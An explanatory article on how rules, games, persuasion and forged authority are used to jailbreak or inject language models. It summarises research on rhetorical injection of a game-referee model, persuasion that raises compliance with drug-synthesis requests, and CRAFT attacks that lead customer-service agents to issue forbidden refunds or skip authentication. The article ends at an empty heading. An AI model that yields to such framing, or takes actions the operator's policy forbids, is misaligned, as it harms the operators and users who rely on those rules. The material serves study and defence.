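# Rules and instructions as an attack surface in language models

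## What a language model's rules are and how they can be used against it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during training to follow rules written in ordinary language. This makes them useful, but attackers can exploit it. People have got models to produce harmful or false text by inventing the rules of a game, arguing their way around a company's policy, restricting the form of the answer or presenting forged documents as authoritative. Rules and instructions are therefore part of a model's attack surface, the points at which an outsider can influence what a system does.

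### How a model comes to follow instructions and refuse some of them

A language model continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model to predict a large body of text. After pretraining alone, a model may well respond to a question with more questions, because its data includes lists of questions. The developer then trains it on conversations so that it replies to requests, and trains it to refuse certain ones, such as requests for help with a crime. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) identify three training objectives: language modelling, instruction following and safety.

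A language model can learn to refuse requests from people who rate answers or from written principles. Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies partly on principles. According to Fortune (2026), the model critiques and revises its own answers against them during training. Both methods produce a tendency to refuse, stored in the same adjustable numbers that produce everything else the model writes. The model is likely to refuse in situations that resemble its training examples, but does so less reliably elsewhere.

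Companies therefore also add safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxing, blocking and monitoring alongside training the model itself.

### Where the rules enter

Besides training, another entry point is the policy that a developer publishes about how its models should behave, which guides the training. OpenAI's policy, the Model Spec, contains an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions to settle which one prevails in a conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no customer can override, from defaults, which customers can. Truthfulness was among the defaults, and a user could set it aside only by an explicit instruction. Because users may do this for ordinary reasons, such as fiction, role play or debate practice, a rule about what to treat as true is not suspicious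 in itself.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found that the ranking was fundamentally unchanged and that users' explicit instructions could still override the user-level principles.

Anthropic leans towards judgement over rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) concede that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, but they worry that rules rarely cover every situation and do damage when a model follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose. They therefore keep a small set of absolute prohibitions and leave most other decisions to the model's judgement. A firm rule gives an attacker less to argue with, but a model that follows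 rules rigidly will also follow a bad one.

In addition to the rules it learns in training, a model receives rules with each conversation. An operator, the company or person who builds a product on a model, writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's messages. A shop might use one to state its refund policy. Users often cannot see the system prompt. OpenAI calls operators' instructions "developer" messages and reserves "system" for its own. The user's message can add more rules, and so can documents pasted into it.

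The last entry point is the required output format. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) notes that output typically has to follow a precise format when another program consumes it. An operator can request the format or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format.

### Rule-based framing and its forms

Rule-based framing means presenting a request as something that stated rules, a game or a formal procedure require or permit. Most of it is harmless, such as playing chess against a chatbot or asking for a letter in a set format. It becomes an attack when the rules are meant to make the model say something it would otherwise withhold or correct.

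Two properties sort the cases well: who supplied the rule, and what the rule governs.

| Supplier | What may be done | What counts as true | What form the answer takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A shop's refund policy | An order to present a false claim as fact | A fixed menu of answers |
| User | Game rules that make a move legal | An invented world with its own facts | "Answer only yes or no" |
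| Third party | A fake policy on a web page | A forged guideline or study | A planted form with no field for doubt |

Who gets harmed depends on who supplied the rule. If an operator writes a refund policy in good faith, a user can attack it by arguing that an exception applies, and the operator pays for the refund. If the operator orders the model to state falsehoods, the user is the victim and usually cannot see the order. A third party who plants a rule in a document can harm both the operator and the user, and the user may have pasted the document in without suspecting anything.

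"Supplier" here means the person who actually wrote the rule. Many attacks make a rule appear to come from someone else. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies attacks by how the attacker constructs the text, with six classes, one for each part of the text that can change while the request stays the same. One class covers text formatted to look as though it came from a source with more authority. Besides the apparent source, the parts include the reason to comply, the situation (a world or a role) and the form of the response. Rule-based framing can work through any of these four, so it is better understood as a family of attacks than as a single technique.

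### Harmful output and misleading output

In safety training, harmful output is content that the developer trained the model to withhold, such as help with a violent act. Misleading output leaves the reader with a false belief, though every word of it may be harmless. Disinformation is false content that someone produces or spreads in order to mislead, but output can also mislead without anyone intending it. In the 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI treated harmful and misleading output separately, listing harmful instructions as one category of risk and inaccurate information under errors of execution.

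A harmless example shows how a rule can produce a misleading answer. Suppose that a town library has never charged children for library cards. A user asks a model whether the library has stopped charging them, and adds the rule "answer only yes or no". This is a loaded question because it falsely assumes that the library used to charge. "Yes" would correctly imply that the cards are free now but would confirm the false assumption, while "no" would imply that the library still charges. The rule excludes the accurate answer, "it never charged".

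Nothing in this request would or should trigger a refusal. The user may simply have wanted a short answer. The rule in the table above comes from the user and governs only the form of the answer, but it determines what the reader will believe about a matter of fact. A model that receives the rule as ordinary text can still break it and correct the premise. If the operator uses constrained decoding to allow only the two permitted answers, the model cannot correct the premise, however much accurate information it has learned about the library.

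### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is text slipped into a model's input that the model treats as an instruction or as a trusted source. A forged medical study can therefore be a prompt injection even if it contains no command.

People often use "jailbreak" and "injection" interchangeably. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to defeat the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, which is to override a trusted instruction with untrusted text. On their account the two overlap, but neither contains the other. Making a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules and extracts nothing dangerous. Someone who talks a model with no system prompt into producing prohibited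 content has jailbroken it without an injection, since there was no trusted instruction to override.

Direct injection comes through the user's own message, while indirect injection comes through a web page, email or file that the system takes in. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the jailbreaker as typically the user, whereas an indirect injection comes from outside the conversation.

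The term "prompt injection" is not used consistently. *LocalAlign* (2026) uses it only for indirect attacks, in which the attacker can alter only outside data and the operator and user are both honest. A defence against prompt injection in this narrow sense may not stop a user who types a forged policy into the chat window.

### Attack success rates, and why they rarely compare

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, put the definition formally. Take a harmful prompt $P$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation $T$, which might wrap the prompt in a game or a procedure, and the model returns a response $R$:

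$$P_j = T(P), \qquad R = M(P_j).$$

The jailbreak succeeds if $\text{Judge}(R, P) = \text{true}$, where the judge is a person or program that decides whether the response $R$ fulfils the original harmful request $P$. The judge is not given the disguised version $P_j$, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted.

The attack success rate is, loosely, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. What studies usually compute is a bit different. With $n$ harmful goals and up to $K$ responses for each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version roughly as

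$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{Judge}(R_{it}, P_i)=\text{true for some } t\le K\big].$$

A goal counts as a success if any of its responses passes. The success rate is therefore the share of goals that succeed, and it rises with the number of tries per goal, $K$, even if the attack gets no better. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, that is 1% for one try and about 60% for 90 tries.

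Published comparisons have made this mistake. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study had used the best of 392 responses per request for its own method but a single response for the rival. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try yields at least one success about 98% of the time. They also sent unaltered requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high randomness setting and got a success rate of 83%.

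The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate even more than the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% under a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, though the phrase-matching judge had counted them as successful attacks.

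A judge can also be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $\text{TPR}$ the share of real successes that the judge catches and $\text{FPR}$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is then

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true attack success rate of $\alpha = 0.5$ and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge has $\text{TPR} = 0.9$ and $\text{FPR} = 0.3$ on one system, the reported rate is 60%. If it has $\text{TPR} = 0.76$ and $\text{FPR} = 0.16$ on the other, the reported rate is 46%. The systems are equally vulnerable, so the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge.

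The choice of model also affects the success rate. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, persuasive rewording succeeded on 22% of requests against Llama 2 and on 100% against Vicuna, another open model, with the same requests and the same judge. Because a success rate depends on the model, the attack, the judge and the number of tries, rates from different studies mostly can't be compared, and a difference of ten or twenty points between them may mean nothing. Comparing two rates from one study can be informative if the study holds the other factors fixed.

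### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed the two standard explanations for why a rule about a game or about the wording of an answer can weaken a model's refusal.

They call the first "competing objectives". Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. In one experiment, they added innocuous-looking style rules to harmful requests, leaving the model little room to refuse in its usual ways. They explain this in two steps. Instruction training favours following the rules, which lowers the probability of the tokens that normally open a refusal. Once the response has opened another way, pretraining favours continuing it, because text seldom reverses itself after a few words.

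To test whether the content of the rules mattered, the researchers reversed the rules so that they encouraged what they had previously forbidden. OpenAI's GPT-4 then produced no prohibited content on any prompt in the set. This is decent evidence that the attack depended on what the rules said, and that a list of instructions alone was not enough. It doesn't confirm the hypothesized two-step process inside the model.

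The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where nobody taught it to refuse. If an attacker puts a request into a form that the model can process but that safety training probably never covered, the model may answer as if the request were ordinary.

Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues tested, against GPT-4 and other models of early 2023. Those models are long out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. The researchers' argument about scale has held up better. They argued that scale alone would not remove competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train for, and that it could widen the gap between a model's abilities and its safety training if the training failed to keep up. Three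 years later, OpenAI reported broad improvement in how well its models match its policy, but named related causes for the remaining failures: training cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

Later researchers have mostly adopted the two explanations as a framework. A survey, *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), applies it to models that also process images. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis, says that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood, and refines it by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, to see whether the combination falls outside what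 safety training covered. Xu and colleagues attribute the success of attacks built on human persuasion and procedure to models' general tendency to be helpful and follow instructions, which is in effect the first explanation.

The two explanations are hard to separate for rule-based framing. Wei and colleagues class restrictions on style as competing objectives and requests for unusual output formats as mismatched generalisation, though both are rules about the form of an answer. An invented game may work because the model follows the game's rules, because safety training contained nothing like it, or both. The library question fits the first explanation, except that instruction following competes with accuracy instead of safety. The scoring that Wei and colleagues used would not have detected the loss of accuracy, since it recorded whether a model gave an on-topic answer, not whether the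 answer was true.

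## A tabletop game referee and the player's arguments

When someone argues a model into giving dangerous instructions, it is hard to tell how much was due to the argument and how much to gaps in the model's safety training. Refereeing a game separates the two, because the player asks for nothing harmful and the model only has to apply explicit rules. *Seduced by the Narrative* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in CoC-Seduce, a benchmark in which a language model referees the horror game *Call of Cthulhu*.

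### The referee's decision

*Call of Cthulhu* is a tabletop role-playing game. Players describe in ordinary speech what their characters do, and a referee, called the Keeper, decides what happens. Routine actions succeed without a roll. The player must roll dice for risky or difficult actions, and the character's skill sets the odds. A player who talks the Keeper out of requiring a roll therefore succeeds at an action that might have failed.

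In the benchmark, the model receives a short description of the scene, which its system prompt defines as objective reality, and a player's statement. It must determine whether the action needs a roll and, if so, which skill applies. Under the system prompt's rule, an action needs a roll if and only if the scene implies meaningful risk or difficulty.

Chen and colleagues write the player's statement as

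$$S = I \oplus R,$$

where $I$ is the intended action and $R$ is the rhetorical style in which the player presents it. The correct ruling depends on the scene and on $I$, never on $R$. Their term "rhetorical injection" covers cases in which the style leads the model to the wrong ruling. In Damianakis and Psounis's terms, this is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the operator's rule.

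The player can describe the same action in four styles. Suppose a character wants to leap from a wet roof to a balcony. In the neutral version, the player says that the character tries to jump. In the authority version, the player adds that the character has long experience of rooftop chases. This is no reason to skip the roll, because the skill score already reflects that experience. In the pseudo-logic version, the player uses bogus physics to explain why the rain makes the jump easier. In the omission version, the player leaves out the danger and narrates the jump as a success.

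Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) wrote the scenes and the statements. For each of 16 skills in each of 4 settings (a 1920s city, a 2020s city, wilderness and ancient China), each model wrote six scenes that require a roll, with one statement in each of the four styles. This gave 16 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 1,536 samples per model and 4,608 in all. Another 768 samples are controls, in which the action is trivial and the rules require no roll. The controls cover only physical skills, such as climbing, and investigative skills, such as listening. Twenty-two models ruled on the combined 5,376 samples.

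The researchers left out social skills such as intimidation because human Keepers differ too much in how they rule on them. Experienced Keepers reviewed every sample and corrected some. A second Keeper then independently reviewed all the samples, and a third checked a random tenth.

A model can make two errors. It can waive a roll that the rules require (a false pass) or demand a roll for a routine action (a false check).

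### Failures by style

The false-pass rate averaged 9.26% across the 22 models, or about one required roll in eleven. The false-check rate averaged 0.08%, or less than one control per model. The table gives false-pass rates by style for some of the models, with the overall failure rate (both errors, all samples) in the last column.

| Model | Neutral | Authority | Pseudo-logic | Omission | Overall |
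|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 22 models | 3.63% | 9.58% | 17.05% | 6.78% | 7.95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.22% | 9.98% | 9.90% | 2.95% | 5.25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.33% | 19.01% | 43.14% | 14.32% | 18.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.69% | 5.21% | 19.53% | 6.08% | 7.18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.69% | 18.92% | 11.28% | 1.91% | 7.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.87% | 0.87% | 9.42% | 3.30% | 3.11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.17% | 2.17% | 9.03% | 6.42% | 4.67% |
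| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.69% | 5.64% | 3.04% | 2.00% | 2.47% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 0.09% | 16.67% | 21.70% | 1.39% | 8.58% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 5.56% | 14.15% | 19.53% | 11.55% | 10.88% |

Every scene appears in all four styles, so the neutral column gives a baseline for how often a model gets the ruling wrong when nobody argues. Pseudo-logic added an average of 13.4 points to that baseline, authority 6.0 and omission 3.2. Pseudo-logic was the most damaging style for 17 of the 22 models. For the other five, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, it was authority. Claims of expertise slightly lowered Gemini 3 Flash's error rate.

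GPT-5.4 had the highest overall failure rate, and it's worth working through how that figure arises. Each style has 1,152 required rolls. GPT-5.4 wrongly waived 96 of them after neutral statements, 219 after claims of authority, 497 after pseudo-logic and 165 after omissions. That is 977 of 4,608, or 21.20%. It made no errors on the 768 controls, so the overall rate is

$$\frac{977 + 0}{4608 + 768} = \frac{977}{5376} \approx 18.17\%.$$

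The controls dilute the overall failure rate, so it understates how often GPT-5.4 gave way. It can also mislead when used to compare referees. A referee that demanded a roll every time, without reading the statement, would fail only on the 768 controls, and its overall rate of 14.29% would be lower than GPT-5.4's. The false-pass rate is more informative, provided that the false-check rate stays low.

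The setting made little difference. Average false-pass rates ran from 8.4% in the modern city to 10.4% in ancient China.

### Newer releases and explicit reasoning

Newer models were not always stricter referees. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, had the lowest overall failure rate of all the models, at 2.47%, while its larger successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, had a rate of 10.57%. GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, did far better than GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Other updates did bring improvements. GPT-5.5 came out within two months of GPT-5.4 and failed less than half as often, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed less often than Sonnet 4.6 (3.11% against 4.80%). The models compared date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and current ones may behave differently.

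Explicit reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, didn't reliably help either. Chen and colleagues label two of the 22 models as reasoning models. One, DeepSeek-R1, was the worst of its family at 16.48%, but it was also the oldest. The two versions of Qwen3-235B offer a cleaner comparison. The Thinking version failed more often overall than the Instruct version, but most of its extra errors came after neutral and omission statements, and it did slightly better against authority and pseudo-logic. Relative to each version's own baseline, pseudo-logic added 14.0 points for Thinking and 21.6 for Instruct. In this pair, the reasoning model was a more lenient referee overall but was no easier to sway with arguments.

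The study includes only two reasoning models, and its labels may not cleanly separate models that reason from those that don't. Qwen3.7-Max, which the study counts as a standard model, averaged 22.7 seconds per ruling, longer than either reasoning model, so it may well have been reasoning too.

### Other explanations for the failures

Models got 3.63% of neutral cases wrong even without rhetoric, which the researchers acknowledge may partly reflect ambiguous scenes or debatable labels. Models also failed far more often on samples written by Gemini (17.00% on average) than on those written by GPT (2.11%). Gemini's rhetoric doesn't fully explain the gap, because its neutral statements also produced more false passes (6.71% against 0.34%), which suggests that its scenes were harder to judge. The comparison between styles is still valid because each scene appears in all four, but the absolute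 rates are less reliable, since the same 22 models would have looked close to immune if GPT-5.4 had written the whole benchmark.

A ruling of "no roll" is also ambiguous. The system prompt told the models to waive the roll for routine actions, which succeed, and for impossible ones, which fail. The scoring treats every waived roll on a risky action as an undeserved success. But some pseudo-logic statements describe methods that could not work, such as using a film of rainwater to jump twice as far. A model that ruled such a jump impossible would get the same mark as a model that let it succeed. The models also wrote a brief reason for each ruling, which could separate the two cases, but the failure rate uses only the yes-or-no decision. GPT-5.4's 43.14% is therefore most safely read as the share of required rolls it waived, and some of those rulings may have gone against the player.

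The near-zero false-check rate also deserves some caution. Chen and colleagues infer that models lean towards leniency, but the players in their samples only ever argue for success without a roll. The controls are also trivial, zero-risk actions, with no combat or professional skills. They show that the stricter models were not simply demanding rolls for everything, but not how the models would handle a borderline action, such as a mildly awkward climb, where a strict referee might well demand an unnecessary roll.

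Finally, each ruling is a single exchange. At a real table, the player can object and try another argument, and the Keeper remembers what happened an hour ago. Repeated exchanges could raise the failure rate by giving the player more attempts, or lower it if the Keeper notices a pattern. The researchers describe their styles as phrasings that players naturally use, and they make no claim about an opponent who adapts.

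They attribute this to training that rewards helpfulness and coherent text, which leads a model to continue the player's statement as a story instead of ruling on it. This explanation is similar to the idea of competing objectives, and neither has been tested here.

### Arguments that a referee should accept

None of the players' arguments in CoC-Seduce points out something relevant that the referee has missed, so none justifies a different ruling. A model that ignored everything except the scene and the bare action would get a perfect score, but it might be a poor Keeper, because players do sometimes come up with a plan that removes the risk.

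Courts face a more serious form of the same difficulty. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a judge must be open to persuasion, or hearing the parties is pointless, but must not decide by the skill of the advocates. To study this in models, they chose 15 appeal cases on which the human judges had split, so that neither answer was plainly right, and varied the quality of the advocate on each side. CoC-Seduce, by contrast, uses fixed correct answers, which make errors easy to count but leave no way to reward a model for yielding to a good argument. A complete test of a referee would need both kinds of case.

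Marking mathematics is closer to the game, because a wrong solution stays wrong whatever the student writes around it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models score faulty solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive remark. All 14 were susceptible. Remarks suggesting that the grader had approved similar reasoning before caused the largest average increase, while appeals to pity often lowered the score. The effects were small. In one of the largest, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score rose by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. That it gave wrong solutions nearly four points out of five without any persuasion seems the bigger problem. Prompts designed to counter the persuasion only partly reduced the effect. The models are old, but the result supports the main point of CoC-Seduce, that wording alone can shift a judgement when nothing forbidden is involved.

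### The Wharton persuasion experiments

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and elsewhere tested the complementary case, where the model should refuse and the user adds a social cue. They used seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (other people do it) and unity (we belong together). For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone.

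In the first experiment, reported in *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with the persuasive ones. Citing a famous AI developer instead of someone who knew nothing about AI raised compliance from 31.9% to 72.4% for the insult and from 4.7% to 95.2% for the drug.

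All seven control prompts made the same drug request without the persuasive cue, yet Meincke and colleagues recorded compliance from 0.7% to 99.9% depending on the wording. The liking prompt had no measurable effect on this request because its control already succeeded almost every time. Incidental phrasing could affect this model's compliance as much as any principle of persuasion, so a ranking of the principles means little, and the researchers warn against reading one into the results. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the conversations.

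The second experiment was larger and preregistered. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They asked for help in making six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type:

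$$3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 2 \times 500 = 126{,}000.$$

Another model scored each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its scores agreed well with human raters' on a sample of 70 conversations. Compliance, counting partial answers, rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The authority principle raised it from 25% to 35%. Commitment, in which the user first gets the model to answer an easier, related request, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

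The 16-point average applies only to requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled. The researchers chose substances in this range, which is sensible for detecting an effect but leaves open whether persuasion works on requests that a model reliably refuses. Some changes in compliance were also much larger than the average. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one substance rose from 6% when the request came from a stranger to 66% when it came from a sister.

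The 39-point and 16-point effects aren't directly comparable as a measure of progress between generations of models, because the requests, prompts and scoring also changed. There is some direct evidence that newer models resist persuasion, however. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance plummets when newer models detect a tactic, so they had to make their cues subtler. The 16-point effect therefore reflects persuasion already adapted to the newer models.

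All three models in the second experiment also refereed *Call of Cthulhu*, which allows a rough comparison. Relative to neutral statements, claims of authority raised the false-pass rate by 18.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 8.8 for GPT-5 mini, but lowered it by 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. In the drug experiment, authority raised compliance for all three. "Authority" meant different things in the two experiments, though. In the game, the player vouches for a character's competence, while the Wharton prompts invoke a famous person. Still, a model's resistance to an appeal on one task is weak evidence about its resistance on another.

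The two studies also test different kinds of persuasion. The seven principles rely on who is asking or on what has already happened between the user and the model, and none of them gives the model a reason to think that its rule doesn't apply. Pseudo-logic gives it a false reason, and on average was the most effective style in the game. Someone who wants an exception to a company's policy can use both, and can also make false claims about the facts of the case.

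### A technique that helps with some models and backfires on others

The best evidence for larger and more recent models comes from *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). The door-in-the-face technique is to ask for too much, get a refusal and then ask for less. Jordan tried it on nine models in August 2026, with 60 questions that each asked for one critical opinion about a type of institution. A model may hesitate over these requests, but they are not dangerous.

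Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the smaller requests when it received them directly and 65.8% after it had refused the larger version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 sol's fell from 58.8% to 43.3%. GPT-5 mini's rate did not change significantly, although the commitment technique had raised its non-refusal rate by 33 points in the Wharton experiment. A model's susceptibility to persuasion evidently depends on the technique, so testing one technique cannot measure it as a whole.

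The reversals don't seem to happen because models detect the tactic, since none of the 5,400 replies that followed a refused larger request mentioned persuasion, though a model might react to a tactic without mentioning it. Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public test sets that six of the models had sometimes refused. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. The technique didn't significantly increase compliance on any model, and Opus 5 became less likely to comply.

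## Customer-service agents and company policy

The referee in CoC-Seduce received the facts of each scene in its instructions. A customer-service agent has to find out the facts of each case, partly by asking the customer, who may lie. An agent here is a language model with software tools that let it take actions such as issuing a refund or cancelling a flight.

### Turning a task benchmark into a security test

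*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM, tests whether agents keep to company policy when a customer tries to get around it. It builds on τ-bench, an existing set of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. In τ-bench, one language model plays a customer with a request, and another plays the agent, which has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. The score depends on whether the agent's tool calls match a list of correct ones. The simulated customer has no strategy for getting around the rules, so a good score is weak evidence that the agent would cope with a customer who does.

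Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the specific forbidden action that the customer wanted. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow anyone to cancel. If the agent calls the wrong tool and the ticket is not cancelled, the agent has handled the task badly, but the attack has not succeeded because the customer has gained nothing.

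To find the forbidden actions for the airline, they ran a second agent with orders to satisfy every customer regardless of policy. If $A_{\text{free}}$ is the set of actions this agent took and $A_{\text{gold}}$ the set of correct ones, the candidates are the actions that appear only in the first set:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{free}} \setminus A_{\text{gold}}.$$

The researchers ignored trivial differences, such as looking up a record, and checked the rest by hand. In 20 of the 50 airline tasks, the customer asked for something against the policy, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket or buying insurance after checkout.

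Most of the shop's customers asked for things the policy allowed, so the researchers changed the policy to require that an agent check a customer's secret token before touching an order or a profile. They also added a token-checking tool that always reports a failure. An ordinary request to change an order thus became an attempt to get past authentication. The resulting 30 retail cases are part of a 50-case benchmark called τ-break.

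### False premises and the airline results

CRAFT, the attack system the researchers built, divides the work among several language models. One picks out the parts of the policy that affect the request. Another chooses a false premise under which the policy would allow the request, and a third lists true facts that the customer should not mention. A fourth conducts the conversation. CRAFT has access to the whole policy, which is realistic for an airline that publishes its fare rules but less so for a company that doesn't publish its policy.

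The table gives the airline results with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. Each rate comes from 80 conversations, four for each of the 20 cases.

| Simulated customer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Reasons about the policy (CRAFT) | 70.0% |
| Applies emotional pressure | 50.0% |
| Pretends to issue new system instructions | 47.5% |
| Insists | 47.5% |
| Has no strategy | 42.5% |
| Uses a well-known generic jailbreak | 35.0% |

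The generic jailbreak "Do Anything Now", which asks the model to play a character with no restrictions, did worse than simply asking. I think the high success rate of customers with no strategy matters more than the ranking of tactics. They got the forbidden action in 34 of 80 conversations (42.5%), so much of CRAFT's 70% is ordinary failure to apply the policy, and reasoning about the policy added the other 27.5 points. The small differences in the middle of the table mean little, since 2.5 points is two conversations.

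Other agents did no better on the whole. Against the same attacker, CRAFT's success rate ran from 53.8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 80.0% for Qwen2.5.

To see which parts of CRAFT mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. Without the model that plans the false premise, the success rate fell from 70.0% to 46.6%, close to the rate for customers with no strategy. Without the model that lists what to conceal, it fell by only 2.5 points, although the researchers describe concealment as important. The main weakness, then, is that agents accept a customer's claims about facts the policy depends on. If a ticket is refundable only with insurance and the customer falsely claims to have it, an agent that doesn't check will apply the rule correctly and still issue a refund it shouldn't.

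Attacks on the retail authentication rule succeeded much less often. CRAFT got past GPT-4o in 2.5% of conversations and past Qwen2.5 in 31.7%, while customers with no strategy succeeded in 0% and 18.3%. One possible reason is that the retail rule specifies exactly which tool the agent should use to authenticate the customer, so the customer's word is plainly not enough. But the two sets of cases also differ in other ways, and agents should arguably never break a rule this simple.

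### Counting repeated attempts

Nakash and colleagues highlight higher retail figures, 6.7% for GPT-4o and 46.7% for Qwen2.5. These are the shares of cases in which at least one of four attempts succeeded. They calculate such figures with a measure called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ trials succeeded, if someone picks the $k$ at random from the $n$ trials in the experiment. With $c$ successes among the $n$ trials,

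$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible picks that contain only failures. Take four trials with two successes, and let $k = 2$. There are six ways to pick two trials out of four, and only one of them picks both failures, so

$$\text{pass@}2 = 1 - \frac{\binom{2}{2}}{\binom{4}{2}} = 1 - \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

With the observed success rate of one half, the formula for independent tries, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives 0.75. This estimate is too low on average when there are few trials, so pass@k counts combinations instead.

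GPT-4o's retail result matches this example. A rate of 2.5% over 120 conversations is three successes, and 6.7% of 30 cases is two cases, so one case must have had two successes and the other one. They contribute 0.83 and 0.5 to pass@2, and $(0.83 + 0.5)/30$ gives the reported 4.4%. GPT-4o therefore broke the authentication rule in two of the 30 cases, and in only some of the conversations for each.

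If a customer can close the chat after a refusal and start again with an agent that remembers nothing, the four-try figure is more realistic. For GPT-4o in the airline cases, it was 85%.

### Reminding the agent of the policy

Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences that change only the text the agent reads. The first tells the agent at the start that the policy outranks the system prompt, which outranks the customer. The second repeats the full policy before every reply. The third repeats only the parts relevant to the customer's request. The table shows the average results of CRAFT's airline attacks across five agents.

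| Defence | One try | Four tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 85% |
| Stated ranking | 64.0% | 84% |
| Full policy reminder | 56.8% | 79% |
| Relevant parts only | 51.5% | 76% |

Stating the ranking barely helped. Repeating the relevant parts helped most, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o's rate fell from 70.0% to 36.2%, while DeepSeek-V3 did not benefit. The researchers had also extracted the relevant parts for each task in advance. A deployed system would have to choose them during a conversation with someone who may be misdescribing the case.

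Reminders can stop an agent from forgetting a rule, but the agent can still apply that rule to a false claim.

### Tests of 2026 models

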